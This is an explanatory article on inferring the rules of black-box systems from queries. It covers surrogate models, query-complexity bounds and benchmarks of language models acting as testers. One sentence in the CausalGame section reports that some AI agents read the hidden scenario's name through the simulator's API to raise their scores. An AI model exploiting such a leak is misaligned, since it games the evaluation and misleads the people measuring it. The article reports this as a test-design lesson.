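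LIME, a widely used method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), produces local descriptions. It takes one case, queries the black box with many altered versions of it, and fits a simple model that gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. In symbols, it chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L is the surrogate's error weighted by that closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. A longer formula has to reduce the error enough to justify its length.

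The tester has to choose how wide a neighbourhood the surrogate covers, and that choice can change the result. Suppose the shop charges $10 more from 37 km onwards. A surrogate for a customer at 10 km, fitted to distances between 5 and 15 km, will show no effect of distance. A straight line fitted to distances from 0 to 74 km rises by about 20 cents per kilometre, with an R² of about 0.75, although the price actually rises in a single jump at 37 km. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) also found, in *s-LIME*, that LIME's surrogate can degenerate as the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero.

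*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends measuring the error of a LIME surrogate separately near the case being explained, near the closest boundary between two decisions, and over the whole data set. This would reveal the straight line's error, which is largest around 37 km.

According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a LIME surrogate can be faithful on average over a neighbourhood and still be unreliable for the cases that matter to the reader, those that share the features the explanation names. One possible reason is that these cases are rare. If an explanation names ten two-valued features and the altered versions vary all of them freely, only about 1 version in 1,024 will share all ten with the original, so large errors there hardly change the average. A tester can check for this by holding the named features fixed, varying the rest, and measuring the error again.

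### Many rules fit the same answers

No finite list of answers is enough to single out one rule. The courier's three fees fit the formula 3 + 0.5 × km + 0.2 × kg, but they also fit it with the extra term

k × (km − 2) × (kg − 5)

for any number k, because the term is zero for all three parcels. The fourth parcel, at 10 km and 15 kg, would show whether k is zero. But the tester could then add k × (km − 2) × (km − 10), which is zero for all four. Each new query rules out some rival formulas and leaves infinitely many others.

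The same is true of machines with memory. According to a University of Warsaw lecture on L*, infinitely many finite-state machines fit the answers to any finite set of membership queries, which is why the algorithm also needs equivalence queries. For example, a shop that gives a discount on every second visit but stops at the hundredth looks the same for the first 99 visits as one that never stops.

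A limit on the system's size makes the problem solvable. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown. But if a machine has r states that all behave differently, a sequence of r − 1 inputs is enough to tell any two states apart. Two machines of up to ten states each can be treated as a single machine of up to twenty, so if they differ, some sequence of at most 19 inputs will show it. In a shop where the only input is a visit, a tester who knows that there are at most ten states can determine the rule with one account and 20 visits. If customers can also return goods, each step has two possible inputs and there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs, so the tester needs something like L* to choose among them.

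For formulas, the corresponding assumption limits the number of terms, for example by excluding interactions among three or more inputs. Many testers prefer the shortest rule that fits the answers. That is a sensible starting point, but commercial rules gain exceptions over the years, and the shortest rule will leave out any that the tester hasn't triggered.

### Different mechanisms can behave identically

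In the previous cases, one more query might have separated the rival rules, but sometimes no query can, as with the two programs for the shop with eight prices. The American mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem for machines with memory in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (*Gedanken-experiments* means "thought experiments"). Two states are *equivalent* if every sequence of inputs gives the same outputs from both. No sequence of queries can therefore distinguish two machines that start in equivalent states, even if they are built differently.

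The every-second-visit discount, for example, could use a switch that flips at each visit, or four states in a loop with a discount after the first and third. Merging the equivalent states of the four-state version gives the two-state one, and L* would return that two-state machine in either case. The smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states, so two testers who both succeed will find the same machine.

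Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz (2020) ran into the same limit with programs in *IReEn*. They trained a neural network to write candidate programs from a black box's inputs and outputs, a task that researchers now also give to language models. The hidden programs controlled a simulated robot on a grid. In each round, the researchers kept the candidate that matched the most answers and gave the network the answers that candidate had failed to match. For 78% of the hidden programs, they found a program that behaved the same way on a large set of new inputs, though its code could differ.

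A tester can sometimes learn about the mechanism by starting from a short list of candidate designs. Real neural networks of different designs rarely behave in exactly the same way, and *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2018) showed that a series of queries can reveal a network's architecture and details of its training. This doesn't contradict Moore, because the networks' answers differed. If two designs on the list gave identical answers to every query, the tester would need another source of evidence, such as documents or staff.

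### Rare behaviour escapes random tests

A system may follow a simple rule almost all the time and do something else in a few cases. Suppose a fault affects 1 input in 10,000. A single random query misses it with probability 0.9999. The chance that 10,000 independent random queries all miss it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the tester has a 37% chance of finding nothing, even after sending as many queries as the fault's rarity seems to require. About 30,000 queries would bring that chance down to 5%.

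The same calculation puts an upper limit on the fault rate when a test finds no faults. If the fault rate is p, the chance of n queries in a row without a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n random queries with no faults, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30, because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 complication-free operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

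After 10,000 queries with no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a system that issues a million quotes a day, that could mean 300 faulty quotes a day. This limit applies only to the mix of inputs the tester drew from. A tester who picks postcodes evenly from a list learns about the share of postcodes with a fault. The share of customers affected may be very different, because some postcodes have far more people than others.

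Random queries are inefficient when the tester can list all the inputs. If the courier overcharges one postcode out of 10,000, a tester who works through the list will find it within 10,000 queries, while random draws will repeat some postcodes and skip others. Listing becomes impractical once the fault depends on several inputs, since 10,000 postcodes and 365 delivery dates already make 3.65 million combinations.

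Knowing the system's structure can help more than extra queries. Earlier studies used knowledge of the hidden program to choose inputs that would exercise all its branches, and Hajipour and colleagues found that random inputs gave much less information. An outsider can't choose inputs that precisely, but can concentrate on places where programmers often make mistakes, such as either side of a cut-off, empty fields, and very large orders.

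A tester might also assume that the system treats similar inputs alike. If the courier sets its prices by district and there are 100 districts, 100 queries, one per district, would replace 10,000. This is a reasonable way to learn the ordinary rule but a poor way to look for faults, because the postcode with the wrong price differs from the rest of its district, and the tester could miss it by querying a different one.

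## How can a tester find out which inputs matter?

The tester has so far worked from a short list of inputs that might matter, but usually nobody outside the operator has one. A pricing system might use any of a thousand facts about a customer, only a handful of which affect the price. The tester then has to work out which ones those are, and whether their list of candidates leaves any out.

### A system as a list of variables

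In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that an investigator should define a system as "a list of variables" instead of pointing at an object, because any object has endlessly many properties and nobody could study them all. A pendulum, for example, has a length and a position, but also a temperature, chemical impurities and a surface film of moisture. The investigator picks a few variables and changes the list until it gives consistent predictions.

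In Ashby's example, an investigator pulls a 40 cm pendulum 30° to one side, lets go, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°, where the minus sign means the other side. So 10° seems to lead to −24°. To check, the investigator releases the pendulum from 10°. A quarter of a second later it is at +3°.

Adding the mass of the bob to the list doesn't help, but adding angular velocity does. In the first run the pendulum was swinging through 10° at about 140 degrees per second, while in the second it started from rest. For small swings of this pendulum,

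next angle ≈ 0.33 × angle + 0.19 × angular velocity

For a starting angle of 10°, the formula gives about 3° if the initial velocity is zero and about −23°, close to Ashby's reading, if it is −140 degrees per second. Including velocity therefore removes the contradiction between the two results.

An investigator who couldn't measure velocity could list the previous angle instead, because two successive angles show how fast the pendulum is moving. A missing variable is often information about the past. In the shop that gives a discount on every third visit, the missing variable is the number of earlier visits.

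### Testing whether the list is complete

The pendulum example suggests a test for any *deterministic* system, one in which chance plays no part. If two queries have the same values for every listed input but give different outputs, the list is incomplete. In the shop with eight prices, a tester who lists only distance and phone use will find that some nearby phone users pay $100 and others $108, so another input must matter. In this case, it is whether the customer has bought from the shop before.

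A list of inputs can be incomplete even if the tester finds no contradiction. If a price depends on distance and on whether the customer is new, a tester who always poses as a new customer will find that distance alone accounts for every price. The tester should repeat the same query on different days and from different accounts, devices and networks, which may expose a missing input. The usual advice to hold everything else fixed is right for measuring an effect, but following it hides inputs that nobody has listed.

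The test also doesn't identify the missing input, which can be as minor as a loose screw. Ashby mentions that rats on apparently identical diets gave inconsistent results until Frederick Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins.

If the contradictions remain no matter which inputs the tester adds to the list, Ashby suggests predicting frequencies instead. Nobody can predict the next colour on a roulette wheel, but the probability of red stays at about a half. Similarly, a tester could report how often each kind of customer gets each price.

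A tester can easily settle for frequencies too early. A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. At a temperature setting of 0, it always takes the most probable token, so its answers to the same prompt should be identical. In practice they often differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

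The team traced the variation to how busy the server was. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, which would make the variation random. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a different result. When the team changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical. The relevant input was other people's requests, which an ordinary user can't see. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies the same explanation to SGLang, another program for running language models.

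### Finding one relevant input by halving

Halving can find a cut-off in the values of one input, and it can also search a long list of inputs. The tester needs two queries with different outputs, because at least one of the inputs on which those queries differ must be relevant. The tester makes a new query by switching half of those inputs from one query's values to the other's. The new output must differ from at least one of the original two, so the tester keeps the new query and an original query with a different output, then repeats the process. Each round halves the number of inputs on which the pair differs.

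Suppose the tester of the shop with eight prices has eight yes-or-no candidates:

1. weekend
2. far from the rival
3. evening
4. gift wrapping
5. phone
6. newsletter subscriber
7. returning customer
8. paying by card

A customer with "no" for everything pays $100, and one with "yes" for everything pays $118. The search then goes like this:

| Query | Inputs set to "yes" | Price | A relevant input is among |
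|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | $110 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–2 | $110 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1 | $100 | 2 |

The last two queries differ only in distance, yet their prices differ by $10. A tester can check that distance matters by repeating both queries.

As in the search for a cut-off, doubling the number of possibilities adds only one query. For 1,024 inputs the search takes 10 queries, not counting the two it starts from. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, give a proof that the method works for any system with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. (A *junta* is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.)

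Finding two queries with different outputs can be the hard part. If a system responds only when ten particular inputs are all "yes", a random query has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it.

### Finding all the relevant inputs

Query 1 gave $110, but answering "yes" to everything gave $118, so at least one of inputs 5–8 must matter too. The tester can find it with two more queries. Setting inputs 1–6 to "yes" gives $110, and also setting input 7 to "yes" gives $118, so input 7, past custom, matters.

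Phone use takes more work to find. The tester holds distance and past purchases fixed, then switches all six remaining inputs from "no" to "yes" together. The price doesn't change for a new customer, but for a returning customer near the rival it rises from $100 to $108, and up to three more queries identify phone use as the cause. The tester therefore has to repeat the search under different settings of the inputs already found, and k yes-or-no inputs have 2ᵏ settings. In the 2003 note *Open problem*, the computer scientist Avrim Blum describes this as building a decision tree, where the tester puts the first relevant input at the top and searches again within each branch.

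Even within a branch, comparing all "no" with all "yes" may miss inputs that matter, so the tester also needs to try mixtures of the two. For example, if the shop charged extra when exactly one of two inputs was "yes", both of those queries would give the same price.

Bshouty and Costa give bounds on the number of queries needed to learn the whole rule when at most k of n inputs are relevant. The bounds leave out constant factors, so the figures below, which use logarithms to base 2, are only useful for comparison:

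| Type of method | Order of queries | n = 1,024, k = 3 | n = 1,024, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random choices: minimum | 2ᵏ log n | 80 | 10,240 |
| No random choices: enough | k 2ᵏ log n | 240 | 102,400 |
| Random choices allowed: minimum | k log n + 2ᵏ | 38 | 1,124 |

In the last row, the tester may also choose each query based on earlier answers. Bshouty and Costa found a method that comes close to this minimum. It needs on the order of k log n + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) queries, where δ is the chance of a wrong result that the tester will accept and is at most 1/k.

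The k log n term covers the queries needed to find which inputs matter. There are about 178 million ways to choose three inputs from 1,024, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so the tester needs at least 28 answers to identify the right three. The 2ᵏ term covers the queries needed to learn what those inputs do, because any of their 2ᵏ combinations might be an exception. If a lender approves only one combination of ten facts, a tester who already knows which ten matter might still need about 1,000 queries to find it.

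Irregular rules still take many queries to learn, even when a rough answer is enough. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) proves that when k of the n inputs matter, a non-quantum method needs on the order of 2ᵏ + log n queries, even if its answer may be wrong for a fifth of all input combinations.

A long list of candidate inputs is therefore less of a problem than a rule that depends on many of them. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles log n, while each extra relevant input doubles 2ᵏ. A tester who can set the inputs should include even candidates that seem unlikely to matter.

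These savings depend on the tester choosing the queries. With random examples, the obvious method is to check every group of k inputs for a rule that fits. Among 1,024 inputs, there are more than 10²³ groups of ten. Blum offered $1,000 for a fast general method for cases of about this size, where k is log n. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the fastest known methods still take time growing as n to a power proportional to k.

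Many practical cases are easier. If each relevant input can push the output in only one direction, the tester can find each one by comparing the average output with and without it. This works in the shop, where using a phone adds $4 on average. The comparison fails when the output depends on whether two inputs match, because neither input alone changes the average output.

### Learning without a complete list

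All these methods start with a list of n inputs. Blum (1992), in *Learning Boolean Functions in an Infinite Attribute Space*, showed that a learner can sometimes do without one. Each example lists only the attributes it has. A pencil might be described as orange, wooden, long and hexagonal, without mentioning that it doesn't fly or breathe. The vocabulary of possible attributes can be infinite as long as each example's list is short.

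Suppose a website blocks any review that contains at least one of r forbidden words. The standard method starts by suspecting every word in the dictionary and crosses off those that appear in published reviews, which would never finish with an unlimited vocabulary. Blum's method starts with no suspects and predicts that the site will publish everything. It then learns from its mistakes:

- If the site blocks a review that the learner expected it to publish, the learner adds all the review's words to the suspects.
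- If the site publishes a review that the learner expected it to block, the learner removes all the review's words from the suspects.

For example, if the site blocks "cheap pills here", any of the three words might be the cause. If it then publishes "great food here", the learner rules out "here".

Each mistake of the first kind adds at least one forbidden word, which the learner never removes because published reviews don't contain any, so there can be at most r such mistakes. If no review has more than n different words, each of these mistakes adds at most n − 1 innocent words, and each mistake of the other kind removes at least one. The total is therefore at most rn mistakes. With three forbidden words and reviews of up to 100 different words, the maximum is 300 mistakes, however large the dictionary. Blum adapted a method of Nick Littlestone's to reduce the bound to the order of r log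 n.

A tester who can submit reviews can do better by repeatedly halving the set of candidate words. If an empty review is accepted and a review of 100 different words is blocked, the two differ on 100 inputs, so seven queries will find a forbidden word. In both cases the candidate inputs come from the examples, so a tester can find a relevant input only if the examples record it. If the site also blocks reviews from certain internet addresses, a learner who sees only the words will never find that out.

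### Noise and inputs that change together

Noise can mislead this search, just as it can the search for a cut-off. If each yes-or-no answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten steps of a search through 1,024 inputs will go right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 93%, but takes 30 queries instead of ten. The tester should also repeat the final pair of queries many times, because if the search has gone wrong, the two will usually give the same answer.

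A tester can also run many overlapping tests at once. In *XRay*, Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues (2014) wanted to know which of a user's emails led Gmail to show a particular ad, so they created extra accounts containing different subsets of the emails. If an ad appeared in many accounts with a certain email and never in accounts without it, that email was probably responsible.

Creating an account for every combination of emails would have been impossible, but the number of accounts needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of emails. As a simplified example, suppose a tester has 1,024 emails and 20 accounts, and tosses a coin for each email in each account to decide whether to include it. The chance that a given unrelated email is in exactly the accounts that show the ad is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that any of the 1,024 emails matches by coincidence is about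 one in a thousand. If the number of emails doubles, adding one account keeps that risk the same.

Lécuyer and colleagues tested the system on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube. It achieved 80–90% precision (the share of reported links that were correct) and 80–90% recall (the share of real links that it found). They could check the Amazon and YouTube results against those services' own explanations of their recommendations, but had to judge the Gmail results by hand. The method may miss an email that only slightly influences an ad.

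Some inputs can't be changed separately. A new customer can't have five past orders, and changing a customer's distance from a shop also changes the neighbourhood, as in the Staples investigation. If two inputs always change together, no search can separate their effects, and the tester should report the pair instead of picking the more plausible one. Sometimes a tester can find a way to separate them, for example by making a computer's browser identify itself as a phone's, which changes the reported device but not the actual one. Someone working from records of past decisions can't do this, and correlated inputs cause many more errors in that case.

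### Where candidates come from

The search can only identify inputs on the tester's list, and an unlisted input can lead it to the wrong one. Suppose time of day isn't on the list, and a shop raises its prices at 6 pm. If the tester sends the fifth query at 6.01, they will attribute the higher price to whichever inputs they had just switched.

Language models can help extend the list. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for factors that influence a model's accept-or-reject decisions but don't appear in its explanations. The software groups similar cases, and a language model reads them, without seeing the tested model's responses, and suggests features that might matter. For each feature, the software creates pairs of cases, one with the feature strengthened and one with it removed. Another model then discards features whose pairs also differ in some other way.

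The researchers compare the decisions with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs whose two decisions match. If b pairs are accepted only with the feature and c only without it, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). With b = 30 and c = 10, the result is 10, well above the 3.84 normally needed for significance at the 5% level. A tester who tries 100 irrelevant features at that level should expect about five false alarms, so a long list needs a stricter threshold or a second round of tests on new cases. The suggestions also come only from what is in the cases, so a model reading prompts about Feynman would have no particular reason to suggest the number of other people using the server.

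For inputs like that, testers need sources inside or close to the organisation. Patents describe inputs that a company has considered using, but companies patent many things they never build. Interviews with current or former staff can reveal inputs that no outsider would guess, though former staff may be describing an old version of the algorithm.

Court documents can point testers to a possible input, as they did with Gmail. According to Lécuyer and colleagues, documents that came to light in February 2014 indicated that Google could have used emails in institutional accounts, such as those it provides to schools, to target ads in people's personal accounts. Google committed that May to disabling the feature. Few testers would have thought to look for the input in a different account from the output. Lécuyer and colleagues suggest that testers can check for this kind of targeting by linking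 an institutional account to a personal one and seeing whether emails in the first correlate with ads in the second.

A document can show that an input is available without showing that a particular system uses it. The FTC's list of data that retailers could use to set prices included mouse movements, which most testers would have left off their own lists. To find out whether a retailer uses them, a tester would have to repeat the same visit many times, using software to vary the mouse movements, and compare the prices.

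## How well do language models reverse engineer black boxes?

A language model can do much of the tester's work, including choosing queries, running code to send them, fitting a surrogate and describing the rule in words. To measure how well it does this, researchers need a black box whose contents they know, so they usually build one.

### Watching and querying

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, built three kinds of black box:

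- short programs that change a list of numbers, for example by keeping only the third number
- formal languages, which are rules for forming strings, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs
- an equation from economics that scores a basket of goods, U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), where xᵢ is the quantity of good i and the tester has to find the weights aᵢ and the exponent r

In one condition, the language model received between 2 and 100 random examples of the box's behaviour and then had to describe the rule without querying the box. In the other, it started with 10 random examples and could then query the box up to 50 times. The main model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

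For comparison, the researchers used Bayesian inference, which gives each candidate rule a probability and updates it after every example. With few examples, GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian method on programs and languages. But GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 examples, while the Bayesian method kept improving up to 100. The Bayesian method has an advantage because its candidate rules are assumed to include the right one, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o stopped improving.

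GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of box when it chose its own queries. In one case the hidden rule was some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o had been given only long strings that fit the rule, so it tried shorter ones. After the box rejected ABCCCC and accepted AABBCCCC, GPT-4o worked out the rule. It then tested the rule on ABCC, which the box accepted.

Geng and colleagues also gave a fresh copy of GPT-4o the queries and answers from one run. The copy did worse than the run that had chosen the queries. They conclude that part of the benefit of choosing queries comes from testing one's own hypotheses, since a query is most useful to the tester whose doubt it settles. However, the original run also wrote an analysis every five queries, and the copy did not. Among runs that chose their own queries, writing an analysis first raised the score by 44% for languages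 and 17% for programs, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the gap.

Two kinds of failure were common when GPT-4o only watched. The researchers read 20 of its very poor descriptions for each kind of box. For programs, 17 of the 20 were *overcomplicated*, meaning GPT-4o read more into the data than was there. For equations, 16 *overlooked* evidence, either by ignoring examples or by settling for a vague conclusion. For languages, 8 were overcomplicated and 11 overlooked evidence. A tester can catch many overlooked examples by running the proposed rule on every recorded query and looking for mismatches.

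Current models far surpass GPT-4o, so its scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and harder boxes. Twelve models tried to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play games such as poker, the longest of which had more than 400 lines of code. A model could watch a program play and write opponents whose moves might steer the game into informative positions, but it couldn't set up those positions directly.

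The researchers measured how much each copy's moves differed from the original's in the same positions, and compared this distance with that of a simple starter program. The best model, GPT-5, reduced the starter's distance by 72%, and the weakest reduced it by 34%. On a scale where 0 means identical play, writing opponents reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20, but GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B did not improve on average.

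The quality of the queries seems to explain much of this. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and other hazards, so that games would last longer and show the program in more varied positions, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still. Choosing queries helps only if the tester can think of good ones, and Rahmani and colleagues found that watching the program without choosing queries was already quite informative.

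### An audit of 32 medical models

Unlike a formal language, a realistic black box has irregularities that nobody designed. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, therefore used real data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries. They trained models on the patients who joined up to March 1995 and kept the later patients for testing. Each model used 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months.

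Four types of model and two outcomes gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy:

- **An underestimated subgroup.** One neural network gave too low a risk for women who had lost part of their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor.** One model treated greater age as protective.
- **An implausible step.** One model's predicted risk jumped for everyone over 69.

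The subgroup and step flaws changed the model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1, which is a large change. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without knowing which had flaws. Its only tool was a calculator that ran Astra's code and returned the audited model's predictions for any patients Astra made up. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 calls, each of which could include many invented patients. Liu and Yang kept a record of every call and checked that Astra had never tried to look inside the model.

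GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 on the later patients' inputs, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate built with an analyst's standard method. They were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. A 128-term formula can still be used to predict the model's output, but a doctor can't read it and see how the model works.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the weakest effect they reversed. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the evidence amounts to 23 successes out of 24 (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%).

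A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and search method. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also asked for those three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show whether it would find other kinds. A general-purpose auditor would be most useful for finding unexpected flaws, since anyone who knows what to look for can write a script.

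### Many small problems

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports, including those that matched planted flaws, and 60% failed. They had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup effect generally had to change the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

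| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row described steps in two types of model built from steps. A model that adds up many decision trees, for example, has many small jumps. The prompt asked for abrupt steps without giving a minimum size, so GPT-6 Astra understandably reported these jumps, and it measured them correctly. The median step was 0.15, enough to move a 50% risk to about 54%. Some were below 0.05 and hardly matter.

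Most of the failed reports described real but small problems, which are still a nuisance to whoever has to read the list. The planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, but users can't rely on the first report alone because they don't know in advance whether the model has a serious flaw. Clean models got longer lists than flawed ones, averaging 17 problems compared with 10. In 11 of the 24 audits of clean models, the first problem listed was not in the model. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each report with further queries before a person reads it. These checks need no patient data, because the reports are about the model.

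### A true description of a model can be false about patients

Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the model that a doctor would not expect, in case the model had learned something new about strokes. The eight clean models yielded 601 of these. For each one, the researchers tested whether the same relationship appeared in the later patients after adjusting for all 25 inputs. They ran the same test on candidates from a simple regression scan of the earlier patients, and on random pairs of inputs:

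| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed a check on earlier patients | Of those, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on earlier patients, GPT-6 Astra and the scan did about equally well. GPT-6 Astra found 19 distinct relationships that held up, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

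A flexible model learns chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones. Querying the model more carefully can't separate them, because it behaves the same way whether a pattern is real or due to chance. To tell them apart in a medical model, a tester needs data from new patients. Likewise, queries can show that a lender's credit model penalises people who move house often, but not whether those people default more often.

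Access to a neural network's weights, its internal numbers, made almost no difference to fidelity. For the two clean networks, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.951 with the weights loaded in the calculator and 0.947 without them. Liu and Yang's earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which used simulated networks, also found that models with a calculator did as well without the weights.

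### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In the medical audit, GPT-6 Astra had information about what each input meant and what kinds of problem to look for. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) gave models much less. They wrote 70 text games and told the player neither the rules nor the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals.

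At least one person beat each game at the first attempt, though some needed more than an hour. The best model in the main comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules. This is good evidence that the games are hard because their rules are hard to discover.

A few weeks later, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) greatly improved models' results on such games by changing how they keep track of what they learn. The model writes its current theory of the game as a program. The software runs that program against every move so far and reports any mismatch, so the model can't easily overlook evidence the way GPT-4o did. The software also stops a planned series of moves as soon as one has an unexpected result.

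GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games without this software and all 21 with it. The software made a larger difference when GPT-6 Astra did less reasoning, raising its wins from 11 to 19. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games with unstated rules, the software raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% to 99.2%. That score compares the number of moves the model made with the number that first-time human players needed.

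Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the software to see which ones mattered. On the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with all of the software, 62.3% without the check against past moves, and 58.8% when it wrote its theory in prose instead of code. In one game without the check, a revision improved the program's predictions for the current level but reduced its agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. A human tester can easily make the same mistake by adjusting a rule to fit the latest surprise without rechecking the earlier queries.

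Operators change their algorithms, which these games don't test because their rules stay fixed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of inputs, some of them irrelevant, and asked them to choose the best of four actions in a series of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. Partway through, without the model being told, one relevant input stopped mattering, another took its place, and the effect of a third was reversed.

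On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Removing the rule change raised scores by 6 points on average. Leaving it in but letting models keep the cases they had already been scored on raised them by 9, so models had trouble finding the right evidence as well as noticing the change. Sending more queries did not guarantee a higher score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent 113 different queries per task and scored 53, while Gemini 3.8 Flash sent 88 and scored 67.

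### Tests that hide a variable

Most of these tests leave out the hardest part of real investigations, which is noticing that an input is missing. The boxes that Geng and colleagues built had no noise and no hidden inputs. Liu and Yang's prompt named and defined all 25 inputs. In AdaExploreBench, the model had to work out which inputs mattered, but every relevant one was on its list. The game logs in RevengeBench recorded the position the program faced at each move. Good results on these tests show only that language models can find a rule when the list of inputs is complete.

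DiG-bench goes a little further, because some of its games show the same text for different internal states. The player then has to work out what the current text leaves out, as with Ashby's pendulum. But the number of games won combines these games with the ones that show their full state.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) deliberately hid variables from the models it tested. Models had to design a drone that would survive its missions, using test flights and damage reports from the drones that came back. In one version, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so the survivors tend to have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna, the obvious response, makes survival less likely. In another version, an unseen mission zone determines both the drone's altitude and the electromagnetic interference that makes it fail, so altitude correlates with failure without causing it.

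The best of 30 models designed drones that survived 68% of the time, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs and 52% for random ones. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the cause correctly. The models were older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may do better. Some agents also found the hidden scenario's name through the simulator's API, which raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers later removed this leak. Anyone who tests an AI system on a black box needs to check for leaks like this.

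The most informative test of how models handle hidden variables is *Unsatz*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who generated 80 simulated systems and gave models a budget for experiments. They told the models what they could measure and set, but not how many unmeasured variables there were. In one system, two animal populations each live on a hidden food store that the other depletes, so they appear to compete directly. To solve a system, a model had to predict the results of experiments it had never seen, including longer runs and unfamiliar conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models each solved between 17 and 24.

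The researchers ran four models on 18 systems with hidden variables, once with those variables hidden and once with them visible. The models succeeded in 8 of 72 attempts when the variables were hidden and 17 of 72 when they were visible. Hiding variables made the task harder, but most attempts failed either way. The models often failed despite having enough data. In 55% of all failed attempts, the researchers could pass the tests by fitting the correct form of the equations to data from the experiments the model had chosen.

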